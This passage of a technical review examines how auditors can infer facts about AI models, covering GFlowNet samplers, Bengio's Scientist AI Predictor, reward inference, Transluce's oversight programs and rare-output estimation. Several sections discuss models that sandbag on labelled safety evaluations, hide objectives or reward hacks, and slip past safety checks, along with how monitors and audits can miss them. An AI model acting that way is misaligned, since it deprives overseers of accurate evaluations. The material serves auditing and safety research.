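The family error was calculated above, and the other two numbers are illustrative. Starting a separate optimization from the network's answer could remove the other two errors, but not the family error. An auditor who sees only the network's output can't divide the total error this way, because that requires the posterior.

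Training also minimizes the average error over queries, so it can leave large errors on rare evidence. If one kind of evidence makes up one training case in 10,000, an error of 5 nats on it adds only 0.0005 to the average. Audits often need such improbable evidence. A family of neural networks that generate the variables one at a time can represent dependence between them and reduce the family error, but some posteriors have no efficient representation.

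### Trajectory balance in GFlowNets

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are trained samplers that build an object step by step. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) presents them as an alternative to Markov chains, which can take exponentially long to move between distant peaks of a distribution. A trained sampler doesn't have to move between peaks, because it builds each object from scratch. One application is drug discovery, where an estimated 10^60 small molecules are feasible.

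The user supplies a *reward* R(x), a non-negative score for each finished object x. The goal is to sample x with probability proportional to R(x). For Bayesian inference, the reward is the prior times the likelihood, so the user doesn't need to compute the normalizing constant.

The network learns a forward policy P_F, which gives the probability of each next step, and an estimate Z of the total reward. An object may be reachable by several routes. A graph with three arrows, for example, can be built in six orders. A backward policy P_B therefore divides each object's reward among its routes by giving probabilities for undoing the steps. The *trajectory-balance* condition requires, for every route s₀ → s₁ → … → s_T = x, that

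$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If it is zero on every route, the sampler is exact. Summing the equation over all routes that end in x gives Z times the probability of producing x on the left and R(x) on the right, because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The sampler therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z, and Z must equal the total reward.

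In the alarm example, the sampler could decide on the valve first and then the sensor. Only one sequence of decisions leads to each outcome, so the backward probabilities are all 1. In the exact solution, Z = 0.0338 and the probability of a valve fault is 0.281. The probability of a sensor fault is then 0.05 if the valve is faulty and 0.612 if it isn't.

Low loss on the routes visited in training is much weaker evidence that the sampler is accurate. Suppose the sampler chooses a valve fault with probability one in a million, and has Z = 0.0243, the total for the two states with a working valve. The loss is almost zero on those two states and about 166 on each state with a valve fault. Because the sampler rarely visits the fault states, the average loss over its own samples is only 0.00017. An auditor who looked only at that average would accept a sampler that puts P(valve fault | alarm) at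 0.000001 instead of 0.281.

GFlowNets can learn from routes that another program chose, so a wider search can find states that were missed. But no finite set of routes limits the error on the remaining routes unless we know something else about them.

Researchers could check early GFlowNets exactly on small problems, as Deleu and colleagues did for posteriors over causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, few enough to enumerate. The sampler's estimates of *edge marginals*, the posterior probabilities of individual arrows, agreed closely with the exact values. With ten variables, there are about 4 × 10^18 graphs, too many to enumerate. As in the alarm example, correct edge marginals don't guarantee correct answers about several arrows together.

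### The Scientist AI Predictor

Scientist AI is a proposal to train a network to answer arbitrary questions about the world with approximate posterior probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates theories and a separate inference machine that uses them to answer questions. The training objective would have a single optimal solution, and more computation would make the inference machine more likely to approach it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the target and the assumptions.

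The central component is the *Predictor*, Q. It takes a statement y and a context x, both in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns a probability Q(y | x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit that Bengio founded, gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. The target is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where D_n is a dataset of n observations and P₀ is a broad prior over causal models, for example one that favours short descriptions. Unlike a language model's probability for a text, P_n(y | x) is the probability that the claim y is true.

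The Predictor can answer directly, in a single run of the network. It can also use an *Explainer*, a second trained component that proposes unobserved statements relevant to the query. Q then samples truth values z for those statements, answers the query given each sample, and averages:

$$\hat{Q}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim Q(z \mid x)$$

For example, let y be a mathematical conjecture and z the statement that a certain proof sketch is valid. Suppose Q assigns z a probability of 0.9, and assigns y a probability of 0.99 if z is true and 0.5 if z is false. The average over samples of z then approaches 0.941, with a typical random error of about 0.03 for 20 samples. If Q's direct answer for y is 0.70, at least one of its answers must be wrong, because together they violate the law of total probability.

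The average isn't an independent check. If the correct posterior probability of the sketch is only 0.2, the average should be 0.598, but it will still come out near 0.941 because Q supplies 0.9 instead of 0.2. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as another source of truth.

The training objective J must satisfy J(P_n) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q. Squared error shows how such an objective can work. If y is true with posterior probability p, and training could draw its truth value from the posterior, the expected loss of an answer Q would be

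$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q-y)^2\bigr] = (Q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Subtracting the last term leaves a loss that is zero only at Q = p. But truth values are hard to draw from P_n, so a practical objective must have the same minimum without requiring those samples. Trajectory balance does this for a fixed set of objects, and Bengio and colleagues cite the 2022 work on causal graphs as an early implementation. They state the property of J as a requirement but don't give a complete formula for the Predictor. Penalizing incoherent answers would not be enough by itself, since coherent answers can be false.

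A unique minimum also doesn't limit how wrong Q can be before training reaches it. If J is a weighted average of squared errors and a query has a weight of one in a million, answering 0.02 instead of 0.98 adds less than 0.000001 to J.

### The accuracy argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computation. Their argument has six main premises:

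1. *The model class contains the truth.* For at least one causal model W, conditioning the prior on W gives the true distribution, P₀(· | W) = P*(·).
2. *The data are informative.* As n grows, the information that the dataset carries about the causal model, I(D_n; W), approaches I(O; W), where O is everything that is observable or deducible from observations.
3. *The objective has a unique minimum.* Only the posterior P_n has J = 0.
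4. *Facts explain what people say.* With enough data, the dominant causal models typically include factual variables with a central explanatory role, and not just records of who said what.
5. *Statements have their intended meaning.* With enough data and computation, the Predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data deductively warrant it.
6. *Training converges.* Let λ_n be the distribution of queries in use and Q_t the Predictor after t training steps. There is a sequence δ_t that approaches zero such that

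$$\lambda_n\bigl(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\}\bigr) \to 0$$

They support the first premise by pointing out that causal models can be programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific model. To support the fourth, they argue that one fact can explain many people's statements. For example, a compound's real properties can account for reports from several laboratories.

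The conclusion includes *epistemic caution*, which means that the Predictor rarely gives a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support. For a tolerance of 0.1, a failure is an answer above 0.95 when P_n is below 0.90, or an answer below 0.05 when P_n is above 0.10. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05, so the convergence premise makes failures increasingly rare once δ_t is below 0.05. The proof is correct, but it adds little to the premise, which already assumes that Q approaches the posterior on almost all queries.

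A similar step covers uncertain events. If the error is at most 0.003 and a safety rule requires P_n(harm | x) to be below 0.01, an answer below 0.007 is enough to satisfy the rule. Bengio presents this step as a way to extend the argument to future harm. Nobody can yet know whether the harm will occur, but the question of whether its posterior probability lies between 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite mathematical answer.

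That answer may take too long to compute, since such threshold questions are hard in the worst case. The premises also give no rate of convergence, so we can't tell from them how much training would bring δ below 0.003. Measuring δ would require knowing P_n. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying this computational uncertainty to future work.

Finite data are a separate problem, because even a perfect approximation to P_n can be wrong about the world if the dataset contains too little information about a hazard. Because convergence is relative to λ_n, the Predictor can also remain overconfident on queries that are rare in use. An audit for unusual failures deliberately includes such queries, so the average guarantee may not apply to it.

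### Contextualization and the human simulator

The human simulator from the vault thought experiment reports what a person would conclude instead of what is true. Scientist AI's main reply is *epistemic contextualization*, which marks every training record as either a fact or a *communication act*. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records a claim with its source and date, so the record is true even if the claim is false. An example is "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward".

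Suppose a laboratory's reports on whether compounds have a useful property are right 90% of the time, while a marketing site claims the property for 80% of compounds whether or not they have it. If the prior probability that a compound has the property is 0.5 and the laboratory reports that it doesn't, the probability that it does falls to 0.1. The probability that the site claims it does is still 0.8. Contextualization lets a user ask for either probability. If a network gave 0.8 as the probability that the compound has the property, its answer would conflict with records of direct measurements.

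Few records outside science would appear as facts. The Explainer must therefore include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever someone claims X. Q must then assign a probability to X during training, even if nobody has verified X. Bengio and colleagues expect "X is true" to keep its ordinary meaning because it has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and claims from many sources. A hidden alternative meaning should need a longer description and compress the data less well.

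The vault tests this expectation. In the earlier calculation, exact inference in the human network gave theft a probability of 0.00001, while the predictor's own network gave it 0.98. In Q, "the diamond was stolen" could have its literal meaning or mean "a careful person would conclude that the diamond was stolen". If both readings explain every training record equally well, the data do not change their relative odds from the prior.

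If the prior gives the readings equal odds, averaging over them puts the probability of theft at about 0.49. That would be a useful warning, and it shows an advantage of keeping uncertainty about meaning in the posterior. But if the prior favours the human reading by a million to one, the probability is about 0.00001, which is too low to serve as a warning.

Verified statements could change this quickly. Suppose someone examines the case after a similar theft and records that the diamond is gone. That record has a probability of 0.98 under the literal reading and 0.00001 under the human reading, so it multiplies the odds of the literal reading by 98,000. Two independent records would overcome a million-to-one prior against it. The proposal also requires past and future events to share causal mechanisms, so records of old thefts are evidence about new ones.

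Without any such record, the multiplier is 1. Requiring a variable called "the diamond was stolen" then makes Q assign it a probability, but doesn't determine which property of the world the variable tracks. Coherence doesn't determine this either, since the human simulator can be perfectly coherent. Description length might favour the literal reading, as Bengio and colleagues argue, but it might favour the human reading if the causal model has no simple counterpart to the word "diamond". To take as a premise that statements have their intended meaning is to assume that the literal reading is favoured in exactly these cases.

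Some variables can never be verified directly. Bengio and colleagues list agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so their probabilities have to be inferred. An auditor who asks whether an AI system intends to deceive its operators must therefore rely on an inferred probability.

The labels can also be wrong. If someone sees a diamond on a compromised camera and records as a direct observation that the diamond is there, that false record favours the human reading by a factor of about 50. A safer record would state only what the camera displayed. It isn't settled which statements count as factual, since LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example, while the formal definition allows only measurements, computations and proven statements.

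Bengio says he can't completely rule out latent variables drifting away from their intended meanings. He suggests tests that compare the variables' meanings with those in an ordinary language model. Such tests could detect many kinds of drift, but might miss a human simulator if the language model reads the statement in the same human way.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that contextualization takes sides on contested questions, such as whether moral claims can be true. They reply that "someone said that torture is wrong" is true or false whether or not the moral claim itself can be true. This reply covers the contextualized statements in the training data, but leaves open what an answer to the moral question would mean. They limit their accuracy claims to statements with a definite truth value.

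Another objection is that publishing a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. The 2025 proposal allowed the system to predict outcomes in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This avoids self-fulfilling answers, but the answers can be inaccurate in the real world. The later design treats releasing an answer as an intervention and looks for a value q that remains correct afterward. If announcing a probability q of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.1 + 0.6q, the consistent answer is 0.25.

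A query may have several consistent answers. If depositors stay calm after any announcement below 0.5 and panic after any above it, both 0.05 and 0.95 could be correct. The surrounding software would then choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. An auditor therefore has to specify whether a query is about the world with or without the answer's release. The released number may also partly reflect the rule for choosing among answers.

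They respond to the objection that the posterior is too hard to compute and the data too limited by proposing safety margins and a refusal to answer when uncertainty is high. This works if the system reports high uncertainty when it is wrong. But a network that has lost one peak of a posterior can be confident because of that error, as the honest-witness fit is, and its stated uncertainty is then too low to trigger a refusal.

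They also argue that approximation errors are unlikely to combine into a serious deception. In their example, a harmful chatbot gets past a Scientist AI safety check only if the Predictor underestimates the danger in 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error independently had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^-20,000. They stress that they assume independence only for illustration. Their theorem instead gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

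A misunderstanding of one word could make errors far more correlated than in the example. If Q treated "harmful" as "something a person would recognize as harmful", all 10,000 answers could be wrong for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic error would be dangerous but argue that it should be rare. It doesn't require deliberate deception, so it could occur even when nothing rewards deception.

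They also concede that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. An internal representation that can't be put into words could contain beliefs that never reach the Explainer. They reply that a dangerous network would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong probabilities, which the training objective penalizes. That penalty can be small when the relevant queries have little weight, which matters for an auditor.

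### Evidence from experiments

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a test of a trained Predictor of any size. Results from existing language models are only indirect evidence, because the design doesn't start from a pretrained language model. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could show whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

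They propose testing pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert a fact or report a claim, along with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They also propose asking factual questions on subjects for which the training data contain mostly claims. This test comes closest to the vault. It would address the unresolved case directly if the experimenters knew the correct answers but kept every verified statement of them out of the training data.

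## Inferring facts about a model from its behaviour

An auditor can also ask about the model itself, such as how often it gives stereotyped answers, and use its responses as data. To compute a posterior, the auditor needs a prior and a *likelihood*, which specifies how probable each response would be for each possible value of the unknown quantity. The likelihood is a simplified model of the audited model, often called a *surrogate*.

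A poor surrogate can cause larger errors than a poor calculation. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to 60 of 100 questions. If the auditor starts from a flat prior and treats the answers as independent, the posterior for the rate has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. But if the questions come from ten templates, and the model answers all ten questions from a template in the same way, the data amount to only ten independent answers and the standard deviation should be 0.14. Both calculations are exact, but the first understates the uncertainty because its surrogate wrongly treats the answers as independent.

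When a behaviour may have many causes, the surrogate can be a regression. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian generalised linear models to estimate how 12 features of the environment affect unsanctioned behaviour. Across 23 language models and 11 test environments, the six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. They also took precautions against circular analysis, the mistake of using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

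### A prior inferred from output probabilities

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) infer a language model's social biases from its token probabilities. Their surrogate for the language model first draws a hidden "bias state" from a fixed prior and then gives an answer that depends on that state. They stress that a language model need not work this way or store such a prior. Their method needs only one reading of the token probabilities per prompt, whereas Zhu and Griffiths had estimated priors by feeding a model's answers back to it.

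Suppose each question has K types of answer, with unknown prior probabilities θ₁ to θ_K. The method describes them by the log-ratios u_k = ln(θ_k/θ_K). For each prompt i, the observation y_i contains the same log-ratios computed from the model's output. If the model gives 0.6 to the stereotyped answer, 0.2 to the opposite answer and 0.2 to "unknown", then y is (ln 3, 0), or (1.10, 0). The surrogate is

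$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad u \sim N(0, \tau^{-1} I)$$

where δ_i is the evidence that the prompt itself supplies and η_i is noise. With m prompts, the most probable u minimizes

$$J(u) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert y_i - u - \delta_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Cheng and colleagues find the minimum by gradient descent. They then use a *Laplace approximation*, which fits a normal distribution to the curvature of J at that point. In most problems this introduces some error. Here J is quadratic in u, and completing the square gives

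$$J(u) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}+\tau\right)\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \hat u = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\delta_i)}{m+\sigma^2\tau}$$

The posterior is therefore exactly normal for this surrogate, and the auditor could replace the gradient descent with an average. Each component of u has a posterior standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m/\sigma^2+\tau}}$$

With unit noise, unit prior precision and 1,000 prompts, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√1001, or about 0.03. The formula doesn't include the observations, so the posterior is equally narrow whether or not the surrogate describes the model. Cheng and colleagues set σ from the variation in the model's outputs, so scattered data do widen their intervals. But with m prompts, the width still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, however badly the surrogate fits.

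### Ciphers and stereotypes

The first test of the method used Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each of 200 prompts presented a random string as text encrypted with a Caesar cipher and asked for the shift. Random strings don't favour any of the 26 answers, so any preference should come from the model. All three models tested had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which may reflect the traditional Caesar shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely.

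Although the strings carry no evidence about the shift, the prompt's wording might. If the words "Caesar cipher" favour a shift of 3 in every prompt, their effect δ is the same each time, so the data determine only u + δ, where u is the model's preference for 3. More prompts with that wording can't separate the two.

A separate check used artificial observations generated from a known prior, with evidence that favoured shifts of 12 or 18. The method recovered the prior, whereas the evidence biased a plain average of the outputs. Because the artificial data came from the surrogate, this check tests the calculation and not whether the surrogate describes a language model.

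The main experiment used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose context is too ambiguous to support an answer, in six categories such as age and religion. They labelled each answer option as matching the stereotype (S), going against it (A) or "unknown" (U). The standard BBQ score is positive when a model favours S over A, but similar scores can come from different behaviour. For example, a model that gives S, A and U probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 has the same difference between S and A as one that gives them 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80, even though the first almost always guesses and the second usually chooses "unknown". Gemma 3 4B showed this kind of contrast between categories, as it rarely chose "unknown" for questions about disability but mostly did for questions about religion.

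That is a useful description of the model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also present the recovered prior as a reason for the biased answers. But they treated the evidence as constant in all their experiments on language models, which makes û almost exactly the average of the observed log-ratios. It therefore summarizes the outputs and can't explain them. Averaging log-ratios also gives a different result from averaging probabilities. For example, if a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.50 on one prompt and 0.99 on another, the average probability is 0.745, but averaging the log-ratios and converting back gives 0.909.

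### Precise inference with a wrong surrogate

A posterior can be narrow and still describe a model wrongly. Suppose a model ignores the content of every BBQ question and gives option A a probability of 0.9 and the other two options 0.05 each. The stereotyped, opposite and unknown answers are each option A in a third of the questions. The log-ratios average out to zero, so the method gives a prior of one third for each type of answer. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±0.015 assuming unit noise, and about ±0.04 if the noise level is estimated from the outputs.

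The model strongly prefers the first position, and it never gives all the answers probabilities near one third on any question. An auditor might still conclude that it has no preference between the types of answer but is far too willing to guess. More prompts would narrow the interval around the same misleading description. In general, a posterior from a wrong surrogate concentrates on the surrogate's best fit to the data, even if that fit is poor.

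Precise inference leaves little uncertainty about u, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the surrogate is correct, meaning that u describes something real about the model. Here the auditor could check the residuals y_i − û. The surrogate predicts a single cloud around zero, but the residuals would form three clusters, one for each type of answer in the first position.

### Different rewards for the same choices

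Even with a correct surrogate, the data may fit several values of the unknown equally well. This is *non-identifiability*, and it is a familiar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behaviour the reward that the behaviour maximizes. Suppose a model chooses between two replies, and the reward of a reply is a weight for being polite plus a weight for being short. The model chooses the first reply with probability

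$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards. In every pair the auditor has seen, one reply is polite and short and the other is rude and long.

| Weights (polite, short) | Chooses polite and short over rude and long | Chooses polite and long over rude and short |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0, 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The auditor's data match the middle column, which is the same for all three rewards. A million more pairs like these would determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. Pairs like those in the last column would quickly distinguish the three rewards. There are other ambiguities that no choice data can resolve. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every reply changes no choice.

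In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address this problem by inferring a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They trained small language models, with up to about a billion parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired completions from each trained model with completions from its original version and assumed that the trained model's completion had the higher reward. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and the likelihood is the formula above with a fixed scale α. Since the posterior has no simple formula, they approximated it with a normal distribution that treats the weights as independent.

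They split the data into five rounds, used each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and measured how much the posterior contracted. They treat contraction as evidence that non-identifiability is falling, and expansion as a warning of conflicting data or a misspecified reward. But for this family of approximations, the best fit must contract in every round. Setting the derivative of the evidence lower bound to zero gives, for the variance v_j of weight j,

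$$\frac{1}{v_j^{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{v_j^{\text{old}}} + \alpha^2\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_n(1-s_n)\bigr]\,(\Delta\phi_{nj})^2$$

Here s_n is the predicted probability of the preference in pair n, and Δφ_nj is the difference in feature j between the two completions. The added term is never negative, so the variance can't grow, whatever the preferences are. Replacing the real preferences with coin tosses would make the variance shrink faster, because s_n would stay near 0.5, where s_n(1 − s_n) is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for a confident prediction of 0.95.

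The independence assumption can also hide the ambiguity that the method is meant to measure. In the politeness and length example, suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data fix their sum to within a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the weights should keep its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The best independent approximation gives it 0.14, as if the data had nearly determined the difference too.

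The results on new text and in further training are better evidence, because they don't depend on the width of the posterior. Over successive rounds, the inferred reward for Llama-3.2-1B predicted preferences more accurately and its probabilities became better calibrated. Bou and colleagues then trained the original model again with the inferred reward. From the second round onwards, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The first round's reward made the model repeat itself, go off topic and stop abruptly, which avoided toxic words but made its text less coherent.

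This shows that the later rewards were close enough to the true one to work for the same kind of training. Another reward that ranks the same texts the same way would pass the same test, even if it ranked unfamiliar texts differently. The researchers also knew the true reward and had the model from before training. An auditor looking for an unknown objective might have neither, and the objective might not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. *IR³* (2026) also reconstructs a reward from a trained model, and uses interpretability methods to find which features of that reward encourage reward hacking.

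### Oversight as inference

An auditor could train a network on the results of many experiments instead of building a surrogate by hand for each question. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) proposes this, based on the hypothesis that every well-defined oversight question is a query about the outputs of a Python program. The program can prompt the model under study, change its activations or fine-tune it, and then measure the result.

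One example looks for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The program works as follows:

1. It receives a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. Another language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The model under study answers each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
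4. A judge model rates the technical skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
5. The program prints whether the average score without the label is more than 1.5 points higher, and then prints the description.

The query is for the posterior over descriptions given that the gap exceeds 1.5. The description comes before the gap in the calculation, so answering the query means inferring a cause from its result. But the program prints the description last, so a network trained to continue such printouts learns to predict the description from the result. Transluce wants to vary which values the programs print and where, so that the network learns to predict any subset of the outputs from the others, which is amortized inference with programs and their results as the evidence.

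The training data need no human labels, because running a program gives its true output. Transluce plans to have a language model write about 100,000 programs based on experiments in published papers, and to run each on about 10,000 inputs. The hardness results still apply, because a program could check whether an assignment satisfies a logical formula and print the result before the assignment.

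Rare behaviour causes a more practical problem. If one description in a million produces the gap, there is only a 1% chance that 10,000 inputs include an example. Transluce therefore plans a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the network reasons, tries out proposals and submits a distribution q. For a search over prompts x and responses y that meet some criterion, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln P_0(x) + \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln q(x,y) + \lambda\, C(x,y)\bigr]$$

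P₀ is the prior over prompts, p is the model under study, and C is 1 if a judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant, this objective is the evidence lower bound, so a proposal can score close to the maximum and still leave out a whole kind of case.

### Plan and results

*Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a plan. Its goals for each stage of training are predictions, and it uses a hypothetical worked example in which the network's judge score rises from 0.09 to 0.66 over three attempts. The abstract of a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026), mentions first results with assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters, including scaling laws for finding prompts that produce a given behaviour. It does not include a measure of how accurate the assistants' posteriors are.

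An earlier paper, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), tested part of the idea by training networks to propose prompts that lead to a chosen behaviour. The prompts elicited every behaviour in a subset of a benchmark of harmful requests, and produced hallucinations 85% of the time in another test. A network can achieve these success rates without giving different kinds of prompt the right probabilities.

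### What running the program verifies

Once the network proposes a description, the auditor can run the program and see whether the gap is real. This check doesn't require trusting the network, but it does need fresh tasks. Suppose that scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, and that the label makes no difference to the model. With 20 tasks, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.63 and exceeds 1.5 by chance in about 0.9% of runs. A search through 1,000 descriptions would turn up about nine false cases. Running those nine again on new tasks would leave an average of 0.08 false cases.

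Even a confirmed gap is only a gap in what the program measures. The label might make the model more cautious or briefer, and the judge might score either as a lack of skill. Transluce's program for hidden objectives looks for a goal that the model's replies advance more than 60% of the time and that the model denies pursuing more than 60% of the time. A model that usually writes short replies, and says it isn't trying to, could meet both conditions without having a hidden objective. In *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a discussion of an earlier Transluce post, a reader raises the related problem that some reward hacks can fool even expert programmers, which makes it unclear how to train an assistant to find them.

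A single confirmed case shows that the behaviour exists, but even many confirmed cases can't rule out others. Similarly, the reward above gives only a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. If r is the overall rate at which the model meets the criterion on prompts from P₀, the reward can't exceed ln(1 + (e^λ − 1)r). With λ = 10, a reward of 3 therefore means that r is at least about 0.0009, apart from sampling error. A reward of zero or less gives no information about r, since the proposal may be poor. Transluce's *propensity bound* is a similar quantity for prompts that the network proposes, and Transluce's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* also describes it as a lower bound.

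How much a failed search for a behaviour should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on how often the search succeeds when the behaviour exists. Suppose an auditor thinks it 50% likely that a model sandbags on some type of task. If the search finds such behaviour 30% of the time when it exists, a failure lowers the probability only to 41%. If it succeeds 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 5%. Auditors can estimate success rates by testing their searches on models with known hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for this, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. The estimate applies to other models only if their hidden behaviour is about as hard to find as the planted kind.

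Running the program doesn't check the proportions in the posterior either. They depend on how often each description appears among the training inputs, which act as the prior. Suppose that 90% of the descriptions are about coding and 10% about biology, and that the gap exceeds 1.5 for 1% of the coding descriptions and 20% of the biology ones. Given a gap, the posterior probability of biology is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 0.69$$

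If only 1% of the inputs were about biology, it would be 0.17. The model under study is the same in both cases, both answers are exact, and every description the network proposes could pass the check.

Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural input distribution could lead to poor inferences, and suggests adapting inputs from real text or generating them with a language model. Neither method ensures that different kinds of input appear in the same proportions as in real use. In the 2025 talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's chief scientist argues that an auditor needs to know how likely a model is to encounter the contexts in which it fails in real use, and proposes measuring this with user data or realistic simulated users.

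## Rare outputs and estimates made without sampling

An auditor may already know which output to worry about and only need to know how often a model produces it. *Low-probability estimation* is this problem for outputs so rare that an affordable number of runs will probably miss them. Let D be a distribution over inputs, M a model, and C a test that gives 1 for the outputs in question and 0 for all others. The quantity to estimate is

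$$p = P_{x \sim D}\bigl[C(M(x)) = 1\bigr]$$

With 65,536 runs, plain sampling almost always estimates an output's probability as 0, whether the true value is 10^-8 or 10^-20. The difference can matter, because a model that processes a billion inputs a day would produce an output of probability 10^-9 about once a day. Wu and Hilton (2024) add in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the inputs may change after testing. If someone is trying to jailbreak the model, a rare trigger can become common.

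Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, and drew every token independently. The model always output the token with the highest *logit* (the score it computes for each token), so all the randomness came from the input. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They had measured these probabilities with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) runs of the model, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

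### Searching inputs or recombining activations

Two of their methods use importance sampling, with a proposal that favours inputs likely to produce the target token. One treats the positions in the input as independent. It changes the probability of token x_i at position i from p_i(x_i) to

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

Here s_i(x_i) is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token raises the target's logit on average, and T controls the strength of the change. This version can miss interactions between tokens, such as when the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens match. The other version weights whole inputs by the target's logit and samples them with Metropolis-Hastings.

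Both versions return 0 if they don't find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as 256 random bits gives an estimate of 2^-256 without a search.

*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) avoids the search by working with activations:

1. Run n random inputs and record the activation vector from which the model computes its logits.
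2. *Whiten* the vectors, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would produce the target token. Split each activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

The 65,536 activations give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities near 10^-9. The program sorts the values of a, so it doesn't have to check every combination.

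The last step assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose b is a single number, and a and b are each 3 on one input in a thousand, −3 on another one in a thousand and 0 on the rest, but are never both nonzero on the same input. Their correlation is zero. If the target requires a + b to be at least 6, the model never outputs the target, but QLD gives it a probability of one in a million.

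Importance sampling did better than QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and both did better than plain sampling. However, their score was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on the same models and the same range of probabilities. *Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the model outputs the target when s is above 0. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K = 0, with L₀ = −∞,

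$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The method estimates each factor in turn:

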